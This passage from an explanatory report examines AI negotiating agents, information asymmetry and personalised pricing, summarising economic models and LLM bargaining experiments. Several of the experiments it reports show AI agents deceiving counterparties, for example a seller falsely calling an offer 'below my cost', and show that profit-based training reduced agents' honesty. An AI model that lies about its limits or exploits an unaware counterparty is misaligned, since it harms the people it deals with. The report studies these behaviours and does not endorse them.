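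*Consumer Privacy and the Market for Customer Information* (Taylor, 2004) reached a similar result for two firms, one of which can sell its customer list to the other. If customers do not expect the sale, the first firm often has a reason to experiment with a high price, because a customer who pays it reveals something the second firm will pay to know. Both firms then prefer being able to trade the data. If customers do expect the sale, some who value the product highly refuse the high price, and the list becomes worthless. The firms would then prefer confidentiality, and the first firm would like to promise never to sell the list.

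That promise may be hard to keep. Taylor describes Toysmart, an online toy shop that had told customers it would never share their information. When it went bankrupt in 2000, its creditors regarded the customer list as one of its most valuable assets, and only a legal challenge by the US Federal Trade Commission stopped the sale of the list. A company that sells a series of products, as large online shops do, may find it practically impossible to commit to ignoring its own records.

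Knowing that a seller is assessing them is less useful to customers who cannot see what the seller has concluded. Bonatti and Cisternas (2019), in *Consumer Scores and Price Discrimination*, modelled firms that set prices using a score based on a consumer's past purchases. When only the firms can see the score, consumers respond less to prices, average prices rise, and consumers sometimes do worse than if they had been naive about the scoring. So telling the bicycle seller only that the buyer may be estimating her limit might not help her much.

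Unawareness can even be an advantage. *Pigou meets Wolinsky* (Groh and von Wangenheim, 2024) models shops that sell different versions of a product to consumers who have to search for what they want. If all consumers understand personalised pricing, it benefits them only when searching is effortless, but this result reverses if none of them know about it. One plausible reason is that a shopper who expects every shop to charge her the most she would pay has little reason to visit a second one, while an unaware shopper keeps looking. Both this model and Acquisti and Varian's are simplified, and which one fits depends on whether the buyer has other sellers to turn to.

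### Why nobody corrects the mistake

Not knowing a fact is different from not knowing that there is anything to know. The woman with the bicycle doesn't know the man's limit, but she knows he has one and can guess at it. If it has never occurred to her that software could estimate her own limit from her messages, she can't assign a probability to that or plan for it. Standard game theory assumes all players at least know which moves are possible. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops this assumption.

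In Halpern and Rêgo's approach, the analyst writes down the actual game and each game that a player might believe is the actual one. In the woman's version, a buyer looks at the bicycle, thinks about what old bicycles sell for and makes an offer. In the agent's version, the buyer also estimates her minimum before making the offer. Halpern and Rêgo then generalise the usual idea of an equilibrium. Each player has a strategy for every version of the game they might believe in, and each strategy must be the best response within its version. They proved that such an equilibrium always exists. It explains how the $205 deal can be stable. As she understands the game, she makes no mistake in accepting, and $205 is a normal enough price that she has no reason to change her mind.

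Halpern and Rêgo also cover the person who suspects that the other side has a move she cannot identify. They add a placeholder for that move to her version of the game, along with her best guess at what would happen if the other side made it. Somebody in this position may reasonably delay a decision in case she learns more.

Economists have a reason to expect sellers in ordinary markets to reveal even unflattering facts. If shops could prove that they don't track customers, those that don't would prove it, and customers would assume the worst of any shop that stayed silent. Of the remaining shops, those with the least to hide would then disclose too, and so on. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) cites earlier research showing that this process breaks down when customers are unaware of the issue. A customer who has never thought about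 tracking concludes nothing from a shop's silence about it.

In their own model, a buyer hires a contractor without having thought of all the costs he might have. If she has overlooked only the possibility that his costs are unusually high, a contractor with those costs tells her, because otherwise she would offer him too little to do the work. Nobody tells her if she has overlooked only the possibility of unusually low costs, because she would then offer less. The informed side corrects her mistake only when it benefits. Like the low-cost contractor, a buyer's agent that has worked out the bicycle seller's minimum benefits from keeping quiet.

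Experience does not always fix the problem either. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) models how players learn about moves they had not thought of by seeing somebody make them. If nobody makes such a move or has a reason to mention it, a player can stay unaware of it however long the game goes on. An AI agent's estimate of a counterparty's position is even harder to discover, because the counterparty sees only the resulting offer.

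### What experiments have measured

These models use invented numbers to show what could happen. The best measurement from a real business is in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022). Dubé and Misra worked with the recruitment website ZipRecruiter in 2015, when it charged businesses looking for staff $99 a month. They first showed new customers randomly chosen prices, then used the results to predict how each type of customer would respond to different prices, based on details customers gave when they registered, such as their state, the kind of job and the benefits on offer.

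By their estimates, the best single price was $327, and the best personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292. Switching to personalised pricing would increase revenue per prospective customer by 19%, from $39.01 to $46.57, and reduce the customers' surplus by 25%, from about $95 to $71 each. Customers would lose roughly three dollars for every dollar the company gained, a lopsided result close to the one for Acquisti and Varian's unaware customers.

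Even so, 63% of the customers would pay less than $327. The customers who would pay the most lose, and they tended to be larger, with around 20 employees compared with 10 for the others. Someone who cares more about small businesses than about the total could therefore reasonably prefer the personalised prices. But $327 is a price that Dubé and Misra calculated. ZipRecruiter had actually been charging $99, and all the personalised prices were higher than that.

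Much of the harm came from the highest prices. ZipRecruiter's managers did not want to charge more than $499, partly because they worried about upsetting customers. With that cap, customers' surplus falls by only 2% compared with the $327 price, and revenue still rises by 8%. Limiting the data protected customers less reliably. When Dubé and Misra simulated a company that could use fewer customer details, customers sometimes did even worse than with full personalisation. This fits the table above, where buyers gained from one amount of information and lost from another.

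Dubé and Misra then tested the capped prices on new customers. Average revenue per prospective customer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at a single price of $249, and $41.59 with personalised prices. Personalised prices earned about 10% more than the $249 price, but with 2,485 customers in the personalised group and 1,430 in the $249 group, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). The experiment confirms that the method can predict how customers respond to prices. The figures for customers' surplus are still model estimates, because nobody can directly observe what a customer would have paid.

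The customers' ignorance also mattered. Dubé and Misra argue that most of them would not find out about the different prices, because ZipRecruiter showed a price only after registration. If they had known, they could have lied about their details to get a lower quote, much as Acquisti and Varian's aware customers hold back from buying on the first visit. Lying would have had a drawback, since ZipRecruiter also used those details to match employers with candidates. Customers would also have had trouble working out which lies would help, because the price depended on 133 pieces of information.

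ZipRecruiter's customers could only accept or refuse. For bargaining, the clearest figure comes from a simulation by Liu, who measured how much worse an agent does when it states its principal's limit. Besides testing language models, Liu wrote a simple rule-based agent that shares useful evidence, asks for a supervisor when the other side claims to have made a final offer, and never reveals the limit. This agent averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal available to an agent that keeps to its duties. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit and changed nothing else about the agent's strategy, the average fell to 0.00.

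Suppose a customer would accept a refund as low as $145 and the highest available is $185. A score of 0.70 corresponds to a refund of $173, so the sentence costs the customer $28.

The drop to exactly zero follows from how Liu built the counterparty, a program with a maximum it can pay. The program starts with a low offer, moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its maximum each time the agent refuses, and accepts any proposal within the maximum. Good evidence or a successful complaint raises that maximum. But once the agent states its limit, the program offers exactly that amount and never moves again. If the agent instead reveals a weakness, such as a deadline or the lack of an alternative, the program gives up no more than half of the surplus, or at most $165 in the refund example. The 0.70 is therefore the loss from disclosure against an opponent that treats the statement as true and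 makes full use of it.

Liu also added the sentence to messages written by two small language models. When a model reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and had not already revealed the limit itself, its score fell by about 0.3. This loss is smaller than 0.70, but these models were also worse negotiators and had less to lose. Adding the sentence also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal, by 18 percentage points for one model and 11 for the other. Liu describes the program as deliberately harsher than current AI counterparties, which often fail to exploit a limit even when they have that information.

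## Do AI agents use what they know against each other?

An AI agent that knows the other side's limit can end up with a worse deal than an agent that doesn't. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), copies of the same language model bought and sold cheap groceries such as rice, salt and bananas. The buyer's reservation price was always higher than the seller's, so both could gain from a deal. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price at the same time. As in Chatterjee and Samuelson's procedure, they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. If six rounds passed without a deal, both got nothing.

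The agents negotiated under four conditions. In one, both agents knew both limits. In two others, only the seller or only the buyer did. In the fourth, each agent knew only its own limit and the range that the other's came from. Five models each played 80 negotiations per condition. When both agents knew both limits, they split the surplus roughly evenly. When only one agent knew both, it took less than half of the surplus, whichever model it ran on.

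| Model | Informed seller's share | Informed buyer's share | Informed seller's honesty (0–4) | Informed buyer's honesty (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29% | 32% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 35% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 37% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 33% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 35% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

Informed Claude Sonnet 4.6 sellers got 29% of the surplus and their buyers got 70%. One negotiation failed. If the man's agent in the bicycle sale had done as badly as the informed Sonnet buyers, it would have paid the woman about $268 despite knowing she would take $200.

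The uninformed agents were also unaware counterparties in the sense used here, because their instructions gave a range for the other side's limit but did not mention that the other side knew theirs.

The informed agents tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 read each conversation alongside both sides' limits and scored the informed side's honesty. An outright lie about its limit scored 0, a misleading but technically true claim scored 1, and keeping quiet without misleading scored 2. The averages were all between 1.0 and 1.3. One Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have taken $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

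Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the dishonesty did not benefit the agents, but their results cannot establish this because they did not compare misleading agents with honest ones in the same position. Honest agents might have done even worse. In individual cases, dishonesty sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. A Claude Opus 4.7 bread seller with a limit of $1.32 claimed that it could not go below $2.30, and the buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus. In an experiment by Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 rejected an offer of $25 as "below my cost", although it had calculated a profit of $2.60 in its private reasoning. The buyer then privately estimated that the seller's cost was somewhat above $25 and raised its offer to $26, close to its own limit of $26.60. The seller refused again, and both got nothing.

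### Why knowing more led to worse deals

Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute the result to anchoring, the tendency of negotiations to end near the first prices named. In their account, the uninformed side opens with an extreme price that doesn't depend on any claim the informed side could doubt. The informed side makes concessions towards that price, and its misleading claims are not credible enough to move the price back.

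A simple rule shows how knowledge could backfire in this way. Suppose each agent opens with the most ambitious price the other side might accept, and they settle at the midpoint. In the rice scenario, the seller's limit is somewhere from $1.20 to $2.10 and the buyer's is somewhere from $2.10 to $3.00. Say the true limits are $1.65 and $2.55. The uninformed buyer opens at $1.20. The informed seller knows the buyer will never pay more than $2.55, so it opens at that price. The midpoint is about $1.88, which gives the seller a quarter of the surplus. If the seller had known only the range, it would have opened at $3.00, and the midpoint of $2.10 would have split the surplus evenly. The rule is only an illustration, but it roughly reproduces the results in all four conditions.

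If that is what happened, the informed agents made a mistake. They could have ignored what they knew and opened at $3.00. The other side did not know it was exposed, so it would have had no reason to respond differently.

Cosentino and colleagues found a similar problem when agents knew the other side's priorities but not its limit. In their car negotiations, they gave one agent, both or neither a ranked list of the other's priorities, and scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The buyer's gain is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much.

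The informed agents understood the lists, and by the middle of the negotiation they had correctly identified most of the other side's main priorities in their reasoning. But sellers mostly used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as those who won that point, with an average difference of less than $1,000. Buyers tended instead to hold back what they believed the seller wanted. The final price was much more closely related to the first price proposed than to how much either side cared about price.

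Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents, before each offer, to name something they would give up and something they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more strategic, but the final contracts were no more efficient. Among agents that knew each other's priorities, the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%.

### When knowledge does pay

Newer models sometimes use exact knowledge of each other's limits ruthlessly. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten of them in a bargaining game where a buyer and a seller take turns. In one version, both agents were told only that a worthwhile deal existed. In the other, both were told both limits. The study's balance score is 1 for an even split, 0.75 for a 75–25 split, 0.36 for a 90–10 split and 0 for no deal. With six messages, exact information raised GPT-6 Sol's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 but cut Grok 4.7's from 0.71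 to 0.17, slightly less than a 95–5 split would score.

Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal in 80% of negotiations without exact information and in all of them with it. When they had exact information, the agent that spoke first took most of the surplus. Sellers got 98.7% of it when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer opened.

Theory predicts an outcome like this. The last message can only accept or refuse, so the agent that sends the first message also makes the last offer. Reasoning backwards from that offer, as in the three-round game described at the start, shows that this agent should get almost everything. GPT-6 Sol had the same information and could also make the last offer, but its score of 0.83 is about what a 70–30 split would earn.

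How evenly the agents split the surplus depended heavily on the number of messages. With only two, one agent makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses. Under these rules, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact information took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Deals were much more even with six messages than with two. Claude Opus 5.5's average balance score rose from 0.24 to 0.92, and GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.06 to 0.83.

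In all of these negotiations, both sides knew each other's limit. The one-sided tests in the appendix are closer to the bicycle sale. In two-message negotiations where the seller opened, giving exact information only to the seller raised the seller's gains for all ten models, compared with telling both sides only that a worthwhile deal existed. When the buyer opened, the seller's gains stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models. The seller could then only accept or refuse, so it had little use for the buyer's limit. The comparison is imperfect because the buyer also lost the assurance that a worthwhile deal existed. In longer conversations, the effect varied between models.

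Erdogan and colleagues also tested one-sided knowledge in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price without discussion. All participants knew how the others' values and costs ranked. The sellers' share of the gains rose when only the sellers also knew the exact figures, and fell when only the buyers did. This happened with all four models tested, so AI agents can use one-sided knowledge to get a larger share in at least some markets.

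Exact knowledge can also lead an agent to take more from the other side than it gains itself. In a bartering game, some exchanges gave one agent more but reduced the total gains. When the agents ran on GPT-6 Sol and the second agent had more opportunity to propose such exchanges, replacing rankings with exact values raised the second agent's gains by 11.1% of the maximum total and cut the first agent's by 22.5%. But with Claude Sonnet 5 or Grok 4.3, both agents did better with exact values. A mediator that knew the exact values found nearly the best possible exchanges.

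### Skilled agents without inside knowledge

An agent can get a better deal without knowing the other side's limit. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. Stanford HAI's figure that buyers with weaker agents pay 2% more comes from this study.

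The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across seller models facing the same GPT-3.5 buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyer models facing the same GPT-3.5 seller. If this holds in real markets, a shop gains more from upgrading its agent than a shopper does.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents with large budgets gave in sooner, even though they were told to get the lowest price. Agents with smaller budgets got bigger discounts on the same products. A generous budget can therefore raise the price a principal pays even if the seller never estimates that budget.

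In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* reported on a Yale study of five leading models, which it did not name. The details match *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), an April paper whose models were already well behind the newest ones. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings. Both sides could look up past market prices, but neither knew the other's price limit.

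OpenAI's o3 got the best deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum, compared with about twice for the others, and then made larger concessions. It took 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of the possible deals, so its high opening price did not drive buyers away. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It got 24% of the surplus, and although it conceded fastest, it closed 86% of the possible deals, the lowest share of any buyer.

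Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues describe o3's method as price discrimination, in which the seller starts high and learns from each buyer's resistance how much that buyer will pay. Their evidence is that o3 sellers took 88% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 68% from other copies of o3. This shows that buyers who give in easily pay more, but not that o3 learned their limits, because Flash and o3 buyers had the same limits for the same listings. The strong models also took a similar share on cheap and expensive items, but they could have done this by adjusting their offers to the market price.

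An aggressive agent can push others past their limits even without knowing what those limits are. In a third of the listings, the seller's minimum was higher than the buyer's maximum, so no price could satisfy both. When o3 was the buyer in these cases, GPT-4.1 sold for less than its own minimum in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, while o3 as the seller never did.

It is less clear how much an agent's instructions matter. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books for employees, the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But Liang and Xu found that the patience written into the instructions mattered more than the model's capability. The contest that produced "Therapist 2.0" tested instructions most directly, since entrants competed by writing them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) found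 that warmth in that contest was associated with better results, and that principles from human negotiation still applied between AI agents. "Therapist 2.0" was explicitly instructed to use what it learned by listening, unlike most agents in the other experiments.

### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents to bargain better. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model negotiates many times and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The reward was the agent's own share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as either the seller or the buyer against an untrained copy of itself whose limit it knew, and they used two training methods for each role.

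Trained buyers moved the average price in their favour by 45% of the surplus with either method. Trained sellers moved it by 35% with one method and 47% with the other. In the bicycle sale, these shifts would be worth between $35 and $47. On the 0-to-4 honesty scale, buyers' scores fell by about 0.35, and sellers' scores fell by 0.44 with one method and 0.72 with the other. The reward did not include honesty, so the agents became less honest by learning to earn more.

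The more aggressive seller pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit. Before training, buyers had gained 63% of the surplus on average. Afterward they lost the equivalent of 3% and would have done better to walk away. This seller also lost many more deals than before, so training raised its average gain by only 18% of the surplus, compared with 31% for the seller that raised prices less.

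It is not clear that the sellers learned to use what they knew. The less aggressive one raised prices by 0.35 of the surplus when it knew the buyer's limit, but by 0.48 when neither side knew the other's, so it seems to have learned to ask for more in general. There is better evidence that the buyers learned to exploit what they knew, since their price advantage was at least twice as large when they knew the seller's limit as when neither side knew the other's.

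The fall in honesty may also partly reflect a fall in generosity. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a buyer whose limit for a bag of salt was $6.17. An untrained seller talked about a fair price and asked for $5.50. A version trained in both roles also talked about a fair price but asked for $7.00, and the buyer paid $6.50. The seller's honesty score fell from 2 before training to 0 after it, although its words had hardly changed. The language model that scored honesty had access to the prices, and may have scored similar words lower because the asking price was higher.

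Training does not always make agents bargain harder. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate successful negotiations by a stronger model, which raised its share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 from 22% to 41%. Reinforcement learning then lowered the share to 20%. They attribute the drop to their reward, which gave no credit for walking away from a bad deal and so taught the agent to close deals. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' reward gave no credit for walking away either, yet their agents became more aggressive. Their agents faced an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, which is probably easier to pressure than GPT-4.1, and this may explain the difference. The large gains from training might therefore shrink against a good negotiator.

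### Why the experiments disagree

One possible explanation is the bargaining protocol. The prediction that an informed agent takes most of the surplus depends on that agent being able to make a final offer, as the man's agent could in the earlier calculation. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' main experiment, both sides named a price at the same time even in the last round, so neither could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But their small-scale test of alternating offers gave similar results. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, participants also named their prices simultaneously, yet the informed side gained. The protocol is therefore at most part of the explanation.

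The number of rounds is a better-supported explanation. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game, the agent that opened always made the last offer, however many messages there were, and both sides had the same information. Yet several models went from taking nearly everything to sharing it as the conversation got longer. These agents could use a known limit to set a single price, but did not hold out for that price over several turns. The sellers in the car negotiations had the same weakness. This explains why an informed agent might lose its advantage, but explaining why it would do worse than an even split also requires something like anchoring.

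The model also matters, since GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 behaved differently under identical rules. Newer models did not always bargain harder. GPT-5.1 took 97% of the surplus when it could make a single offer, while the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 agents lost out when they were informed. No model appeared in both experiments, so comparing the experiments cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the rules.

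The kind of information also differs. An agent that knows the other side's limit knows what price to hold out for, while one that knows the other side's priorities still has to work out a trade across ten terms. Cosentino and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Deng and others in which models exploited one-sided information when bargaining over price alone. But Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents also bargained over price alone, and they failed to do so.

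Training may matter most for commercial agents. The agents that made poor use of what they knew were general-purpose models with short instructions, but a company that wants a tougher negotiator can train one. Each of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' training runs took at most a day on eight chips, which almost any company could afford. However, they trained only a small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and none of these experiments trained one of the strongest current models to seek profit.

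## How do people fare against AI negotiators?

In the few experiments where people negotiated with an AI, they mostly did about as well as they do against each other. But the AI in those experiments did not have secret knowledge of people's limits. No published study appears to have tested someone in the bicycle seller's position, bargaining with an AI agent without realizing that it knows her limit.

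### A game with nothing to hide

Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using the three-round game described at the start. Three groups of 26 students in Osaka played it in March 2026, dividing 100 points per round. One group bargained with each other. Another bargained with GPT-5.4, and the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. The third also bargained with GPT-5.4, but the AI's points could become part of a student's pay. Each student played ten rounds, and one round picked at random determined the pay.

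| | Student against student | Student against AI | Student against AI whose points could pay a student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average first offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among students' 130 first offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| First offers below 50 that students accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

Students offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered each other. They were not reliably more generous when a person might receive the AI's points, but they were more willing to accept a poor offer. They rejected 18 of the AI's 129 offers below 50 when nobody could benefit from its earnings, and only 3 of 126 when somebody could. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that rejecting an unfair offer punishes whoever made it, and people hold back when the punishment would fall on another person. If so, people may be more likely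 to accept low offers from an agent that mentions the person it works for.

Students may also have let the AI earn more because they thought this would raise their own pay. The instructions told them only that their pay might depend on the AI's earnings, not that the points would come from an AI playing against someone else. The significance test also treated every response as independent, although the same 26 students produced all the responses in a group, so the p-value (below 0.001) makes the result look more certain than it is.

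The students earned no less against an AI than against each other. Their average pay, including a fixed fee of 500 yen, was 2,265 yen against the AI with worthless points and 2,242 yen against each other, or about 44 points in both cases.

GPT-5.4 was a mild opponent, though. As first player it offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds, although in theory it could have offered 16. It also rejected 41 first offers from students, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had refused. An agent trained for profit, like those in the previous section, would probably be tougher. Since both sides knew all the rules and discount rates, there was also no private limit for GPT-5.4 to discover.

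### What people offer a supposed AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a much larger online experiment, in which 2,234 people in the United States bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were human, so any difference in treatment came from the label.

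In groups with both labels, players presented as AI earned £0.73 per round and players presented as human earned £0.88, a gap of about 18%. Players presented as AI also got into slightly fewer agreements (83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for players presented as human), but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they did join. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered on average 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI" in their opening proposals. The earnings gap hardly changed over ten rounds.

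The amount was also nearly the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, at £0.15 per round compared with £0.16 for an independent AI. This agrees with the Osaka result that people do not make better offers to an AI when a human benefits. Someone who sends an agent that is openly an AI to bargain may therefore start at a disadvantage, however skilled the agent is.

People might offer an AI less because they expect it to accept less or because they care less about treating it fairly. Godazgar and colleagues cannot tell which reason applies. The earlier experiments that Fu and colleagues review also had mixed results. In one, many people preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. In another, people were more likely to reject a bad offer from an AI than an equally bad one from a person, but less likely to reject an AI's offer when it favoured them.

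### Trusting the AI's price

In both games, the players could see exactly how much there was to divide. The bicycle seller has to guess what her bicycle is worth, and an AI's offer could influence that guess.

Shen and Jin (2024), in *Bargaining with algorithms*, ran five studies covering retail, business-to-business and private sales. People adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm had made the offer, because they believed algorithms were precise and knew the market well. If a shop asks $900 for a sofa, for example, a shopper who would have offered a human salesman $750 might offer the shop's algorithm $820. The effect was stronger among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds and weaker when the researchers cast doubt on the AI's accuracy.

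In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier quotes a laboratory experiment that also suggests people expect AI to reason well. Each player picks a number, and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the others to do so, they all pick zero. People picked lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them picked zero.

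If the bicycle seller knows that an AI made the $205 offer but not how it chose the price, she might trust it more than the same offer from a man at her door. This is a guess, since Shen and Jin studied scenarios and did not test algorithms that had estimated a particular person's limit. Such trust would be misplaced, because the AI based the $205 on her minimum and not on what other buyers would pay.

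*Haggling with a bot* (Chen and Huang, 2026) provides the clearest case of people doing worse against an AI. Human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with AI suppliers. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, most results resembled those of negotiations between people, except when retailers bore the inventory risk and the two sides could only exchange offers. The AI suppliers then got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

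Inventory risk is the risk of being left with unsold stock. A retailer who buys 100 coats at $60 each and sells only 70 has spent $1,800 on unsold coats. In conversation, she can point out this risk and ask for a lower price to offset it. If she can only enter a price and a quantity, she cannot make that argument. This may be why the restriction hurt her, although the summary does not establish the reason. If so, conversation can help someone whose position might be exposed. The bicycle seller's messages gave away her deadline, but messages would also let her argue for a better price.

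### People and AI in separate games

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and a purpose-built program in the same game. People played only with people, and each type of AI agent played only with its own type, so the results show how the groups differ but not who would win if people played against AI. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) similarly compared human negotiators with four language models.

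In Qian and colleagues' game, three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 per chip, so two players can both gain by trading a colour that one values more than the other. In the three-colour version, groups of people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gains and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse, with 42% to 45% across the versions. Both models date from May 2024.

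People and GPT-4o reached similar totals but bargained differently. People tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave. The language models often gave more than they asked for, and the other models usually accepted. Qian and colleagues warn that people may start to bargain harder if they realise their opponent is this generous.

The purpose-built program did best, with 74% to 80% of the possible gains. It proposed trades that gave it more chips than it gave up, and other players often turned them down. It used Bayes' rule to learn from their answers, much as Alice's insurer did. For example, if a player agrees to give up a blue chip for a green one, the program infers that blue is worth less than 50 cents to that player.

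This inference could go wrong against people. The program assumes that others accept any trade that leaves them better off, but the students in Osaka regularly rejected offers that would have paid them more than their own counteroffers. If a player refused an offer because it seemed unfair, the program would infer that she valued the chips highly and might then make a better offer. Refusing unfair offers could therefore protect an exposed person even if she never suspects that the other side is estimating her limit.

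### The experiment nobody has run

Researchers could also use Qian and colleagues' method of assigning values to test the bicycle seller's situation. They could give each participant an item and promise to buy it back for $200 if she did not sell it. They would then know that her reservation price was exactly $200.

An experiment could have an AI buyer negotiate with three groups of sellers. The AI would know only a range for the first group's limit. It would know the exact limit, $200, for the other two groups, but researchers would warn only the third group of this before the negotiation. The difference in price between the first two groups would measure how much sellers lose when the buyer knows their limit. The difference between the second and third groups would measure how much of that loss a warning prevents.

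It is hard to predict from the existing experiments how people would fare against AI negotiators. The informed agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested did badly, perhaps because the uninformed agents opened with extreme prices. A person who is unsure what her bicycle is worth might not open with an extreme price, and the AI's knowledge could then help it more. But she might also refuse a low offer that an AI agent would accept.

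It is also unclear whether a person would reveal as much as an AI agent does. The contest entry "Therapist 2.0", for instance, negotiated with other AI agents. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose testing whether warmth from an AI gets people to trust it and share information as readily as AI counterparts do. They say the evidence is mixed on whether people negotiate with AI as they do with each other.

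### Do people notice a worse deal?

The best evidence comes from Project Deal, the market in which AI agents traded the belongings of Anthropic's employees. Agents negotiated on both sides, so it did not test how well people bargain themselves. But the goods were real, and the employees judged the results afterwards.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees in San Francisco a $100 budget each and an agent that posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking them for approval. It ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed. They would exchange goods in only one version, and they did not learn which one until after they took a survey.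 That version used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, agents running Opus, the stronger model, earned $2.68 more than Haiku agents as sellers (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as buyers (p = 0.015). The median price was $12, so each difference was about a fifth of a typical sale. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Zhu and colleagues had found a similar advantage for stronger models in simulated sales. However, the price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

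Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so received about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who did so did not pay less.

Afterwards, the employees rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1, unfair to one side, to 7, unfair to the other. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Satisfaction, rated on another seven-point scale, was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 28 employees who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

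Anthropic concludes that the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. That is plausible, but the survey was too small to establish it. The ranking would have reached the usual standard of statistical significance only if at least 20 of the 28 people had preferred Opus, and the satisfaction data are compatible with a difference of half a point. An average near 4 can also hide disagreement, because deals rated 2 and 6 average 4.

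Still, a price disadvantage of about a fifth barely affected what people said about their deals. Used goods have no obvious correct price, so someone who gets $38 for a broken bike may be pleased to be rid of it. The employees had even seen their results from all four markets before they answered, whereas a seller in an ordinary market sees only the deal she made, which should make a bad one harder to recognise.

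The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which makes the agents. They traded with colleagues, mostly for small sums, using money Anthropic had given them. People may look more closely at the price when they sell a car to a stranger. The disadvantage came from having a weaker agent, not from an exposed limit. But a seller whose limit is exposed would have the same difficulty noticing the disadvantage, because she too would need to know what price she could otherwise have got.

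An agent can also serve its principal badly by misunderstanding what she wants. In Anthropic's later book market, Project Swap, each agent had a five-minute chat with its principal and then ranked ten books for her. When two of the books were compared, the agent and its principal preferred the same one 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because of how they traded.

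### Evidence from real markets

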